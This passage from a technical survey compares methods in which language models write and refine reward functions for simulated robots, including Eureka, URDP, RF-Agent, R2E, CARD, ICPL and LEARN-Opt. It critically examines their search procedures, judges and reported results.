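where R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two rollouts and β is 0.9. If A earns 3 and B earns 2, the formula gives a probability of 0.71. A single odd judgement therefore does not force a large change in the weights.

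In the cabinet task, GPT-4 gave higher ranks to rollouts with longer pulls, and the weight on pulling rose until the robot pulled. In a task where two arms push a chair, the success rate was 0.69 with the original weights. Steps 1 to 4 alone raised it to 0.74, the suggestions in step 5 alone to 0.76, and both together to 0.84. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.10 to 0.16, so only the combined gain looks substantial. The method had a much clearer effect on picking up a cube and inserting a peg, where policies trained with the original weights almost never succeeded.

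The weights change while the policy is learning. In the cube task, they first favoured approaching the cube, then gripping it, then carrying it to its goal. Zeng and colleagues observed that a new policy trained only on the final weights may do worse than one trained through all the changes. An engineer may therefore need the whole sequence of weights, which acts as a kind of training schedule, to get the same result.

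Zeng and colleagues also compared their self-alignment method with Eureka on three tasks. Self-alignment had a success rate of 100% on opening a door and 94.54% on opening a pair of scissors, while Eureka's best rates were 0% and 0.24%. Eureka also used at least ten times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). However, the Eureka policies trained for only five epochs, or passes of the training algorithm, before each round of feedback, and Zeng and colleagues note that visible progress often took hundreds or thousands. The comparison therefore mostly shows the effect of evaluating reward functions too early in training.

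Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, tries to find doubtful components before tuning them. The language model writes several versions of each component. A program compares the versions as text and, with the help of a model trained on code, by meaning. Each component then gets an uncertainty score:

U = 1 − max(text similarity, similarity in meaning)

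If the similarities are 0.5 and 0.9, U is 0.1. The language model rewrites any component with a high score. Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses earlier results to choose the next values to try, then tunes the constants of each component separately. In Mo's example, a four-legged robot should walk at 1 m/s without falling or jerking. The speed component is 1 minus the relative error in speed, so walking at 0.8 m/s scores 0.8. Stability and smoothness have their own components, and the program adds all three.

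Mo reports an average success rate of 65.6% on the 20 tasks for two robot hands, compared with 55.3% for Eureka and 56.9% for Text2Reward. On nine other robot tasks, the average score was 5.62, compared with 2.66 for Eureka and 2.78 for Text2Reward, on a scale where the human-written baseline scores 1. Removing the uncertainty step increased the number of training iterations needed, and tuning the constants with the language model was slower than tuning them with Bayesian optimisation.

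These are large gains, but the reasoning behind the method has two weak points. First, the versions can agree and still be wrong. If the model wrote the fading speed penalty the same way every time, the uncertainty score would be close to zero. Second, tuning the components separately ignores how they interact, and the cabinet robot failed because reaching and pulling competed. The result then depends on the weights in the final sum, and Mo says little about how the program finds them.

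### Checks before training

Most systems first run the code briefly to check it for errors. Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues, executes each function and returns any error message to the model, which corrects the code until it runs. This reduced the share of faulty functions from about 10% to near zero.

They also examined 100 functions that GPT-4 had written from a description alone, without this feedback.

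| Result | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| Used a variable that belongs to a different object | 6% |
| Invented a variable that does not exist | 3% |
| Wrong syntax or mismatched array sizes | 3% |
| Imported the wrong package | 1% |
| Ran without error | 87% |

Most of the failures involved names, which is consistent with how much names mattered in the previous section. These failures are also the easiest to repair, because Python's error message usually identifies the variable.

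In Eureka, Ma and colleagues generate 16 candidates at once and discard the ones that fail instead of repairing them. Zeng and colleagues report that 9 of 16 ran with the original GPT-4 model, and measured an average of 11 with a slightly newer one. The search therefore loses many candidates, but it is very unlikely to lose them all. If each candidate independently has a 7 in 16 chance of failing, the chance that all 16 fail is about two in a million. The failure rate is probably higher than in Text2Reward because Eureka's code must also meet the stricter rules of a compiler for graphics processors.

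Running the code doesn't show whether it rewards the right thing. The fading speed penalty runs without an error, and so does the first draft that rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away. Xie and colleagues describe another example, in which a robot must place one cube on another and let go. The robot stacked the cube but kept holding it, so a person asked for a correction. After a second round of comments, GPT-4's code included a line that gave a bonus of 3 for letting go and a penalty of 3 for holding on. But that line is inside a block that runs only while the robot is gripping the cube, so the robot can never receive the bonus. The penalty still pushes it to let go, so the mistake is probably harmless here.

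A slightly better test would catch some of these errors. An engineer could evaluate the function on a few chosen states and check that the better ones score higher, or that spinning at 1.5 radians per second is penalized more than spinning at 0.7. CARD's ranking check, described in the first section, does something similar with recorded rollouts, and Li and colleagues have a second model review the code. Such tests depend on somebody choosing the right states. They would also have passed the cabinet reward, which correctly scored an open door above a closed one. The flaw was in how a half-trained robot could earn reward along the way, which became visible only in training.

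## Searching over many candidate rewards

Most systems search over many candidate reward functions because some flaws appear only during training. The best-known search is Eureka, whose prompt and code are described in earlier sections. Later systems keep much of Eureka's design but change how they choose which candidates to try in training.

### How Eureka searches

For each task, Ma and colleagues used GPT-4 in the following procedure.

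1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidates from the same prompt. They differ only because the model's output is partly random.
2. The system trains one policy on each candidate that runs and scores it with the fitness measure.
3. A program summarises how training went for the best candidate. Ma and colleagues call this summary the reward reflection.
4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate with its reflection and writes 16 new versions.
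5. After five rounds, the system returns the candidate with the highest score from any round.

The researchers repeated this search five times per task and kept the best reward function. They then trained five new policies on it and averaged their scores.

This adds up to 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 candidates per task, but fewer trained policies, because some of the code fails. If 9 to 11 of every 16 candidates run, as Zeng and colleagues counted, the search trains between 225 and 275 policies. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, so all five searches for a task could take most of a working week. Searches are this fast only because the simulator, Isaac Gym, runs on graphics processors, which speeds up training by as much as a thousand times.

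Each round passes only its best candidate to the next, so GPT-4 has to build on that candidate even when an earlier round produced a better one. The earlier candidate can still be chosen as the final reward.

### Reward reflection

A single score shows how well a candidate did but not which part to change. The system therefore records every component, the fitness measure and the length of the attempts at regular points during training. GPT-4 receives these values with three rules for acting on them. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a component hardly changes, GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should rescale it to a proper range.

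Ma and colleagues print an example in which one robot hand throws an object to another. In this test the search started from the human-written reward, which combines the object's distance from its target position with its rotation away from a target orientation:

exp(−10 × distance − 0.2 × rotation)

The reflection included these values:

| Recorded value | Start | End | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
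| Distance | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Rotation (radians) | 2.21 | 2.20 | 2.16 | 2.27 |
| Success rate | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The distance halved, but the rotation stayed at 2.2 radians. That is about 126 degrees, the average for an object in a random orientation, so the hands had not learned to control how the object turned. GPT-4 noted that this component had not moved and changed the reward to

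exp(−12.5 × distance − 0.1 × rotation)

The success rate rose from 0.33 to 0.64. However, GPT-4 wrote that the new version should be more sensitive to rotation, when its code had halved the weight on rotation. The edit probably helped because success on this task depends only on the object's position, not its rotation.

In the hand-turning task from the previous section, after receiving the reflection, GPT-4 added a spin penalty with the same fault as the one discussed there. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 successful turns in a row.

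To measure what the component values contribute, Ma and colleagues removed them from the feedback, leaving only the fitness measure. The average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses for the more complex robots. They also tested whether revision helps by comparing two rounds of 16 candidates with 32 first attempts. The first attempts did worse on both sets of tasks. This is good evidence that revision helps, but it does not show how 80 first attempts would compare with all five rounds.

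### Results on 29 tasks

The test covered 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Nine of the tasks come with Isaac Gym and include running, flying a quadcopter, opening a cabinet and turning an object in one hand. The other 20 are the two-handed tasks of Bi-DexHands. The researchers who designed the tasks wrote the human baselines.

The Isaac tasks measure fitness in different units, so Ma and colleagues convert the results to a human-normalised score:

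(Method − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

Here "Sparse" is the result of training directly on the fitness measure. Suppose an ant-shaped robot runs at 1 m/s when trained on the fitness measure, at 6 m/s with the human-written reward and at 7 m/s with the generated one. The generated reward then scores (7 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 1.2, while the human-written reward always scores 1.

According to the abstract, Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties. In the detailed results, Ma and colleagues write that Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with the human-written reward on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

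The 52% is an average over all 29 tasks, and Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. Without the cap, a few tasks would dominate the average. One generated reward for the cabinet task scored 11.98, partly because the human-written reward does poorly there, which makes the score's denominator tiny.

The comparison favors Eureka in one respect, because its result is the best of five searches that each used the fitness measure to choose a winner, while the baseline is a single function that wasn't selected this way. It also puts Eureka at a disadvantage, because the training settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards. The result shows that an automatic search with a fitness measure and a fast simulator can match or beat the benchmark's own rewards on most of these tasks. An expert who could also train hundreds of policies might do as well as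 GPT-4 or better.

Ma and colleagues also compared the values that generated and human-written rewards gave to the same behaviour. The correlation was mostly weak and in a few cases negative, even where the generated reward did better. They suggest that Eureka can find design principles that go against human intuition, but the two examples they print support different conclusions.

The first is the cabinet reward that scored 11.98. It adds exp(20 × opening), where "opening" is the distance the drawer has moved. If the opening is in metres, this component is worth about 7 at 10 cm and about 2,400 at 39 cm, where the task counts as solved. The two components for reaching and gripping the handle add at most 2 together, so the robot has no reason to hold the handle and stop, as it did with the badly weighted cabinet reward in the previous section.

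The second example, for turning an object in one hand, looks more like a mistake. Its orientation component gives 1.00 to an object that is half a turn away from the target. A perfectly aligned object gets either 1.00 or 1.65, depending on which of two equivalent sign conventions the simulator reports. The policy still scored 1.45. A low correlation with the human-written reward can therefore come from a good idea or from a bug that didn't prevent training from succeeding.

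### Pen spinning and human feedback

The most widely shown result is a simulated five-fingered hand that spins a pen. Eureka wrote one reward function for turning the pen to a target orientation, and Ma and colleagues used it to train the hand in two stages. The hand first learned to reach random orientations. It then continued training on a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin, and learned to complete many spins in a row.

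A policy that trained only on the spin sequence could not finish it even once, and neither could the policy from the first stage alone. All three policies used the same reward function, so success depended on the order of training, which people had designed.

The search can also start from a reward written by a person. Ma and colleagues did this on several two-handed tasks, and the result beat both the human-written reward and Eureka's usual search on every task. When the task was pouring from a kettle into a bucket, one revision raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.91. In that revision, GPT-4 raised the pouring component's maximum contribution to the reward from 0.5 to 5. The researchers' explanation is that people know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them.

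In a final test, a person's comments replaced the automatic reflection. GPT-4 wrote one candidate reward per round to make a humanoid robot run. The person reported that the first policy moved in squat jumps, the second walked like a duck and the third hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then dropped a penalty for a low torso that it had added earlier, and the person had to ask GPT-4 to restore it.

Ma and colleagues showed 20 students videos of two runners in random order, one trained with human comments and the other the best from Eureka's automatic search. A large majority preferred the runner trained with human comments, although it was slightly slower. The fitness measure counted only speed, so the automatic search did not select for the gait that people liked. The study compared only one pair of policies, so it cannot show how often human comments would lead to a better result.

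### Duplicate candidates and lost progress

Eureka does a training run for every candidate that executes. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, argue that many of these runs are wasted because the candidates often differ only in wording. In one pair they print, both functions reward an ant robot for forward speed and subtract 0.01 times the sum of its squared actions, but the first component has a different name in each (`forward_velocity_reward` and `velocity_reward`). Both candidates scored 2.012. A second pair differs just as little, and both candidates scored 0.059. The examples are convincing, but two pairs are too few to show how common such duplicates are.

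URDP compares candidate reward functions before training. It groups two functions together if their similarity, either as text or in meaning, is above 0.95, then trains with one randomly chosen function from each group. This saves training runs. But two functions that differ only in whether a term is added or subtracted are almost identical as text, so URDP could discard the correct one.

URDP also gives each component an uncertainty score, which is 1 minus the share of candidates that contain a similar one. If 12 of 16 candidates reward speed, the speed component has an uncertainty of 0.25. Yang and colleagues write that unusual candidates should get more training runs because they may contain new ideas. Their printed pseudocode does the opposite, since it divides the number of runs by the uncertainty score.

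The second change is to have the language model choose only the components of the reward function, while Bayesian optimisation sets their constants, as in Mo's later method from the previous section. In an example on the hand-turning task, the first reward function had a human-normalised score of 0.93, and tuning the constants raised it to 1.17. The model then replaced one of the components, which brought the score to 1.58, and more tuning raised it to 1.88.

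To show why the numbers need separate treatment, Yang and colleagues print four successive reward functions from their own run of Eureka on the humanoid running task. The components stay the same throughout:

reward = a × speed + exp(−b × |speed − average speed|)

The average covers all the copies of the robot that the simulator trains at once. The second component is presumably meant to encourage steady running, but it is also highest when every copy stands still. The table compares one robot that starts moving at 1 m/s with the others, which stand still and receive 1.00.

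| Round | a | b | Reward for moving at 1 m/s | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.37 | 2.27 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

In the first round, a robot that started moving gained reward, but from the second round on it lost reward, and the scores collapsed. The model had reduced the weight on speed for "better scaling", according to its comments in the code. It was probably following the rule about components that are much larger than the others, but here the large component rewarded the task itself.

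Yang and colleagues report that Eureka's performance got worse during the search in 23% of Isaac tasks, and that in 75% of these cases the model had changed only the numbers in the reward function. For URDP, they report that performance got worse in 1% of tasks. Since 1% cannot be a share of nine tasks, the percentages may be shares of rounds or searches instead.

URDP was tested on 35 tasks, the 29 from Eureka and six from ManiSkill2, with DeepSeek-V3 used for every method. The first pair of columns below shows how many training runs each method needed to reach its best result. The second pair shows the scores when both methods had the same number of runs.

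| Tasks | Runs, Eureka | Runs, URDP | Score, Eureka | Score, URDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac (9) | 68.7 | 39.5 | 1.61 | 3.42 |
| Two-handed (20) | 80.1 | 57.8 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| ManiSkill2 (6) | 98.7 | 32.3 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

The Isaac scores are human-normalised and the others are success rates. URDP needed 28% to 67% fewer runs. Its gain in score on the Isaac tasks is 113% by these figures, although the paper's text gives 132%.

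When Yang and colleagues let the language model tune the constants instead, with the same number of training runs, results fell on all three sets of tasks. This is consistent with the evidence in the previous section.

### Keeping the whole history in a tree

URDP avoids some wasted runs but still discards most of the information from earlier candidates. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every candidate in a tree, where each new reward function is a child of the one it revises. Each candidate is stored with its code, a short description of the idea behind it, its score and the training feedback.

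To decide which branch to extend, they use Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from programs that play board games. It follows the child with the highest value of

Q + λ × (√(2 ln(N_parent + 1) / N) + v)

until it reaches a candidate with no children. Q is the candidate's value on a scale from 0 to 1, and N counts how often the search has used that branch. The last term, v, comes from the language model, which imagines how an expert would carry out the task and rates how well the reward function fits. This helps early on, when nearly every policy scores zero and Q says little.

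Suppose the search has used branch A 20 times and branch B 4 times, and their values are 0.90 and 0.65. Leaving out v, and with λ at its starting value of 0.4, A scores 1.13 and B scores 1.16, so the search tries B. λ falls steadily and reaches 0.1 three quarters of the way through the search. At that point the same two branches would score 0.96 and 0.78, so the search would choose A. The search therefore explores neglected branches first and concentrates on the best ones later.

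A good result also raises the value of the candidates it came from. Each parent's new value is 0.3 times its old value plus 0.7 times its best child's value, so a parent at 0.2 whose best child is at 0.8 rises to 0.62. The search can therefore return to a weak reward function if one of its revisions scores well.

Each time the search extends a branch, the language model writes eight new candidates under five instructions. Two change the parent's components, two change its numbers, and two combine it with high-scoring functions from elsewhere in the tree. One builds on all the revisions that led to the parent, and the last must take a completely different form.

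Gao and colleagues tested RF-Agent on seven Isaac tasks and ten two-handed ones. Each method could train up to 80 candidates per Isaac task, the same number as a single Eureka search without restarts, and up to 512 per two-handed task. On the Isaac tasks, they ran each method with both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-4o. The table gives the average human-normalised scores, and the figures in brackets are recalculated without the cabinet task.

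| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.63 (0.83) | 2.00 (1.19) |
| RF-Agent | 1.70 (1.25) | 2.68 (1.34) |

The cabinet task distorts the averages because the human-written reward succeeds only 11% of the time and the fitness measure alone 4%. The score's denominator is the difference between these rates, 0.07, so RF-Agent's 79% success rate with GPT-4o gives it a score of almost 11. Gao and colleagues did not cap scores at 3, as Ma and colleagues had. Without this task, RF-Agent still leads, but by much less.

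On three of the easier two-handed tasks, including stacking blocks, Eureka's rewards led to less than half the success rate of the human-written rewards, while RF-Agent's matched or slightly exceeded it. Gao and colleagues invented two tasks for the ant robot so that the language model could not reproduce a known reward function. With RF-Agent's rewards, the ant succeeded 73% of the time at lying on its back and 82% at running to a checkpoint and returning, compared with 64% and 52% with Eureka's.

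Further tests suggest that the variety of instructions matters. Using only the two kinds of edit to a single parent lowered the score by 18% on the running ant and 16% on a hand-turning task. Using only the instructions that draw on several earlier candidates lowered it by 22% and 15%.

Keeping this history costs very little. On the ant task, RF-Agent spent about $0.32 on the language model and Eureka spent $0.18. The main constraint is training time. On a machine with four consumer graphics cards, a search took about 9 hours for an Isaac task and 40 hours for a two-handed task. RF-Agent uses this time better, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not reduce it.

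### Dividing the work into roles

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) uses a simpler memory, a pool of the five best reward functions found so far. The first round works as in Eureka. In each later round, the language model writes 16 candidates in three roles, each with its own prompt.

- *Explorer* receives the best function and another from the pool, and must propose something different from both.
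- *Guardian* receives only the best function and makes cautious changes, such as smoothing a component or correcting its scale.
- *Evolver* receives two functions from the pool and combines their strengths.

The second round has 12 Explorer candidates and two each from Guardian and Evolver. The share of Explorers shrinks each round and reaches zero in the fifth. On a hand-turning task, Explorer candidates scored 4.9 on average, compared with 18.8 for Guardian and 17.7 for Evolver. Most new ideas were therefore bad, which is a good reason to try them in early rounds and stop in later ones. When Chang and colleagues used a fixed split of 5, 5 and 6 instead, results were worse on all four tasks tested, including removing the cap from a pen, where success fell from 0.90 to 0.73.

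R2E was tested on six Isaac tasks and eight two-handed ones, with Qwen3-Max as the language model and 80 candidates for every method. On the Isaac tasks, its average score was 2.49, compared with 2.15 for RF-Agent and 1.46 for Eureka. Without the cabinet task, the averages were 1.36, 1.26 and 1.13. REvolve, which keeps a population of reward functions, ranked between Eureka and the newer method both here and in the comparison by Gao and colleagues. R2E also had the highest average success rate on each of the eight two-handed tasks.

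### Better search, more training or stronger models

These gains over Eureka must come from how the search uses its training runs and language model, because the methods had the same number of runs and the same model in each comparison.

More runs do help as well. Chang and colleagues varied both the number of rounds and the number of candidates per round:

| Rounds × candidates | Total | Ant running | Hand turning | Pen cap |
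|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 16 | 4.83 | 16.58 | 0.39 |
| 5 × 4 | 20 | 6.08 | 19.07 | 0.60 |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 6.57 | 20.93 | 0.75 |
| 3 × 16 | 48 | 5.76 | 20.63 | 0.65 |
| 5 × 16 | 80 | 7.26 | 23.45 | 0.90 |
| 7 × 16 | 112 | 7.68 | 24.07 | 0.92 |
| 5 × 24 | 120 | 7.98 | 24.40 | 0.95 |

Five rounds of 8 candidates did better on all three tasks than three rounds of 16, despite using fewer candidates in total. This supports Ma and colleagues' conclusion that revising helps more than sampling. A better search can also reach similar scores with fewer candidates. Eureka scored 6.59 on the ant task and 19.24 on hand turning with 80 candidates, while R2E did about as well with 40 on the ant task and 20 on hand turning.

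The choice of language model matters about as much as the search method. In the RF-Agent table, leaving out the cabinet task, switching Eureka from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o raised its score by 0.36. Keeping GPT-4o-mini and switching to tree search raised it by 0.42. With GPT-4o, tree search added only 0.15. A good search seems to make up for some of a small model's weaknesses, and a stronger model has fewer to correct. The advantage of elaborate searches may well shrink as models improve, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

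Luck also affects which candidate scores highest, because these searches usually judge each one by a single training run, and results vary from run to run. If 16 candidates were equally good and this variation followed a normal distribution, the highest score would on average be 1.8 standard deviations too high. When Gao and colleagues retrained Eureka's final reward for the hand-turning task, the standard deviation was about 1 successful turn. The rise from 9.29 to 10.43 in Eureka's own example could therefore be chance.

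For their main results, all these researchers retrain the winning reward function five times, which corrects its final score but can't undo a wrong choice made during the search. The margins of error reported for RF-Agent and R2E also come from repeated training on one final reward function. They don't include the variation between searches, and a second search could find a better or worse function. RF-Agent's large lead with the small model would probably hold if the searches were repeated, but the 0.10 gap between R2E and RF-Agent with the cabinet task excluded might not.

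## How candidates are judged: fitness measures, people and models

The searches in the previous section all rank candidates with a fitness measure that a person wrote beforehand. Many tasks have no such measure, so a person or a model has to decide which trained policy is best. Researchers can swap the language model or the training algorithm fairly easily, but the judge is harder to replace because it determines which tasks a system can handle and how many candidates it can compare.

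### What each kind of judge costs

Once written, a fitness measure can score any number of policies in the same way with almost no extra effort. For simple tasks, it takes one line of code. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) scores a running robot by its average forward speed, and a cabinet-opening robot by the share of time steps in which the drawer is far enough open. CARD, the system described in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024), needs only a signal for whether each attempt succeeded.

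Ma and colleagues argue in the Gran Turismo paper that writing the fitness measure can be as hard as writing the reward function. "Good sportsmanship" in a car race, for example, has no obvious formula. A measure can also miss part of the task. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked for a humanoid robot that pushes a package gently to a target. A measure that checks only where the package ends up gives a perfect score to a robot that throws it there.

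A person would notice the throw at once, but the person's work grows with the number of candidates. Finding the best of 16 videos takes 15 comparisons, and comparing every pair takes 120. The person also has to come back after each round of training, often hours later. Text2Reward limits the work by having the person comment on only one policy per round, while REvolve uses human ratings of driving. With In-Context Preference Learning, which Yu, Tan and colleagues present in *ICPL* (2024), the person only picks the best and worst of six videos.

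A model can judge as many videos as the budget allows, but its choices are useful only if people would mostly agree with them. In Gran Turismo, the model that judged videos agreed with human experts 74% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time.

| Judge | Systems | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness measure or success signal | Eureka, URDP, RF-Agent, R2E, CARD | Code that scores a policy or detects success |
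| Person | Text2Reward, REvolve, In-Context Preference Learning | Comments, ratings or choices during the search |
| Metrics that a model writes | LEARN-Opt | A text description of the system and the task |
| Model that watches rollouts | Reward Design Agent, Gran Turismo | An instruction, and a check that the model agrees with people |

The groups overlap somewhat. In Gran Turismo, for example, a person comments on the policy that the model has chosen.

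### CARD: testing a reward function on old rollouts

CARD works on one reward function at a time. A language model writes the code, and an ordinary program called the Evaluator prepares the feedback without calling the model again. After training, the feedback includes the learning curves, much like Eureka's reward reflection. It also lists values at regular intervals from the rollout with the highest total reward and the one with the lowest.

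The main novelty is a test before training. By the second round, CARD has rollouts from the first policy, and the simulator has marked each one as a success or a failure. The Evaluator calculates the reward that the new function would have given to each rollout. In its strict form, the test requires

lowest average reward per step among successes > highest average reward per step among failures

CARD accepts a reward function when the share of correctly ordered rollouts exceeds 0.8. Otherwise, it skips training and shows the language model this share and the details of two rollouts.

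Sun and colleagues compare average reward per step because many simulators end an attempt as soon as it succeeds. Failed attempts therefore last longer and can collect more reward in total. Averaging makes the comparison fairer, but it can hide a serious flaw. Suppose one attempt succeeds after 40 steps with a reward of 0.6 per step, and another fails after 200 steps with 0.3 per step. The successful attempt has the higher average, so the function passes. But the totals are 24 and 60, or about 20 and 26 with a discount factor of 0.99. Training maximises the total, so a robot would do better under this function by putting off success until time runs out.

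Sun and colleagues tested CARD with GPT-4 Turbo on 12 simulated robot-arm tasks, six each from Meta-World and ManiSkill2. It matched or beat Text2Reward, Eureka and the fixed interface from *Language to Rewards* on all 12. It did about as well as the human-written baseline or better on ten tasks, and was clearly better on three of them.

CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka, mostly because it made three requests to the language model instead of 96. The test on old rollouts can avoid at most two training runs per task, because CARD generates only three reward functions and always trains a policy with the first. The test also needs some successful rollouts to compare with the failures, so it offers little help on a task that the first policy never solves.

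The feedback from the test did help on a door-unlocking task. A first revision, based on training results, had no effect. After feedback about the order of the rollouts, the model added a large bonus for success, in effect adding a sparse reward to its dense one, and the success rate rose considerably.

Later systems extend this early check. The Gran Turismo system filters candidates by how well they agree with a model's past choices between rollouts. Ma and colleagues found that this agreement predicted training results well above chance only after about 100 recorded choices. Their searches collected 40 at most, so the filter probably contributed little. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation, uses three stages, each needing more computation than the last. It first screens candidates with analytical rules, then refines them with rollouts from a lightweight model, and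 trains full policies only in the last stage.

### Choosing between videos

In-Context Preference Learning (ICPL) keeps Eureka's loop but removes the fitness measure. In each of five rounds, the language model writes six executable reward functions, and the system trains a policy on each. A person watches a video of each policy and picks the best and the worst. The model then receives the code for both reward functions, the values of their components during training, and a summary of how the winning functions changed between rounds.

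Yu and colleagues measure human effort by the number of pairwise comparisons. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the other five takes four, so each round takes nine and five rounds take 45. Choosing the best of the five winners takes four more, for a total of 49.

The first test of ICPL used a simulated person who always chose according to the fitness measure. The language model, GPT-4, never received the scores. The baselines were PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF, three older methods that train a neural network to predict preferences and use its output as the reward. The table shows results on four of the nine Isaac tasks. Each figure is the best of five experiments.

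| Task | Best older method, 15,000 comparisons | GPT-4 without feedback | ICPL, 49 comparisons | Eureka, with fitness measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant running | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 10.86 |
| Humanoid running | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 9.06 |
| Hand turning | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 11.53 |
| Cabinet opening | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ICPL did better than the older methods with less than 1/300 of the comparisons. But GPT-4 without any feedback also beat them on all four tasks, so most of the advantage comes from GPT-4's existing knowledge of robots and code and from the task description, which the older methods do not use. The preferences added a smaller gain, such as from 9.35 to 12.04 on the ant task. Results varied a lot between experiments, with standard deviations of about 2 on this task, so the lead over Eureka may be chance. Still, choosing the best and worst seems to give the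 model about as much useful information as the scores do.

Feedback from real people helped less consistently. Five volunteers repeated the experiment on five of the tasks. With their feedback, the ant scored 11.14 and the hand 10.74, lower than with the simulated person but higher than without feedback. The running humanoid scored 8.39, almost the same as its 8.31 without feedback. These searches also used GPT-4o, while the figures without feedback come from an older GPT-4, so the newer model may account for some of the gains. The researchers left out a task in which a robot dog follows random commands, because people could not tell from a video whether it was obeying.

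ICPL is most useful for goals that are easy to recognise but hard to define. When the instruction was to make a humanoid "jump like a real human", the most common result was a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which would satisfy a measure of height above the ground. In the first round, the volunteer instead chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs, although it never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping.

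Twenty other volunteers compared ICPL's final jump with the best one produced without feedback, and 17 preferred ICPL's. They all judged the same pair of videos, so their votes show only that one search went well, not how often others would. Yu and colleagues also note that participants had to wait several hours between rounds.

### From pairwise choices to a ranking

ICPL needs only the best and worst policy from each round. Other systems collect many separate choices between two policies, which may contradict each other, and have to combine them into a ranking. The Gran Turismo system uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each candidate a positive strength s and assumes that the judge prefers A to B with probability

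s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A program then finds the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose a judge compares three policies for the cube task and makes 15 choices for each pair, each based on different rollouts.

| Pair | Recorded choices | Probability if strengths are A = 4, B = 2, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 10 times, B 5 times | A: 4/6 = 0.67 |
| B and C | B 10 times, C 5 times | B: 2/3 = 0.67 |
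| A and C | A 12 times, C 3 times | A: 4/5 = 0.80 |

The strengths 4, 2 and 1 fit these choices exactly. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well. If the judge had never compared A with C, the first two rows would still give the same strengths, which predict that A beats C 80% of the time, so a judge can skip some pairs. But if the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A equally often, all three strengths are equal, and the search has no clear winner to build on.

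In Gran Turismo, the model makes one choice for each of the ten pairs among five policies. Because every pair has exactly one comparison, Bradley–Terry gives the same order as counting wins. Bradley–Terry is more useful when some pairs have more comparisons than others.

Elo ratings, which are best known from chess, use the same probability formula on another scale and change after every comparison. The expected result for a candidate with rating R is

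E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R) / 400))

and its new rating is R + 32 × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The factor 32 is a common choice that controls how fast ratings move.

Suppose A, B and C all start at 1,500. When A beats B, their ratings become 1,516 and 1,484. B then beats C. B had an expected result of 0.48, so it gains 17 points and rises to 1,501, while C falls to 1,483. A then beats C, and the ratings end at about 1,530, 1,501 and 1,469. With many more comparisons at the rates in the table, the gaps would settle at around 120 points, which means each candidate is twice as strong as the next.

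Elo gives more weight to recent results, so the order of the comparisons affects the ratings. That suits chess players, whose strength changes over time. A finished policy doesn't change, so it makes more sense to fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons at once, although Elo is convenient when new candidates keep arriving.

The self-alignment method described earlier uses the same formula to adjust the weights of a reward function, with strengths based on total reward. *AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to train a neural network that favours simulated accidents in which the self-driving car under test is at fault.

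### LEARN-Opt: writing the measure from the task text

In LEARN-Opt, by Cardenoso and Caarls, a language model writes the fitness measure as well as the reward. The model receives a text description of the system, which lists its observations and actions, and a sentence stating the goal. It then writes the fitness measure in the first round.

1. A planner model works out what good behaviour would look like and proposes a metric.
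2. A coder model turns the metric into Python and tests it on recorded data.
3. The coder writes a second function that ranks candidates by the metric.
4. The system repeats these steps to create three separate analysers.

Each analyser picks one candidate, and the majority choice is selected. Later rounds reuse the same code, so judging adds no further calls to the model.

Cardenoso and Caarls tested this on five simulated tasks, mainly with GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model. They ran ten searches per task, each with five rounds of eight candidates. They then trained each final reward function with four new random seeds and scored the policies with measures they had written themselves. Eureka and a second version of LEARN-Opt also used these measures during their searches. The table gives the average over the ten searches, with the best search in brackets.

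| Task and measure | Human-written reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt with human-written measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 (7.82) | 5.30 (8.07) | 7.01 (7.49) |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 (5.90) | 4.46 (5.42) | 4.53 (5.14) |
| Cabinet, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.07 (0.26) | 0.15 (0.52) | 0.16 (0.54) |
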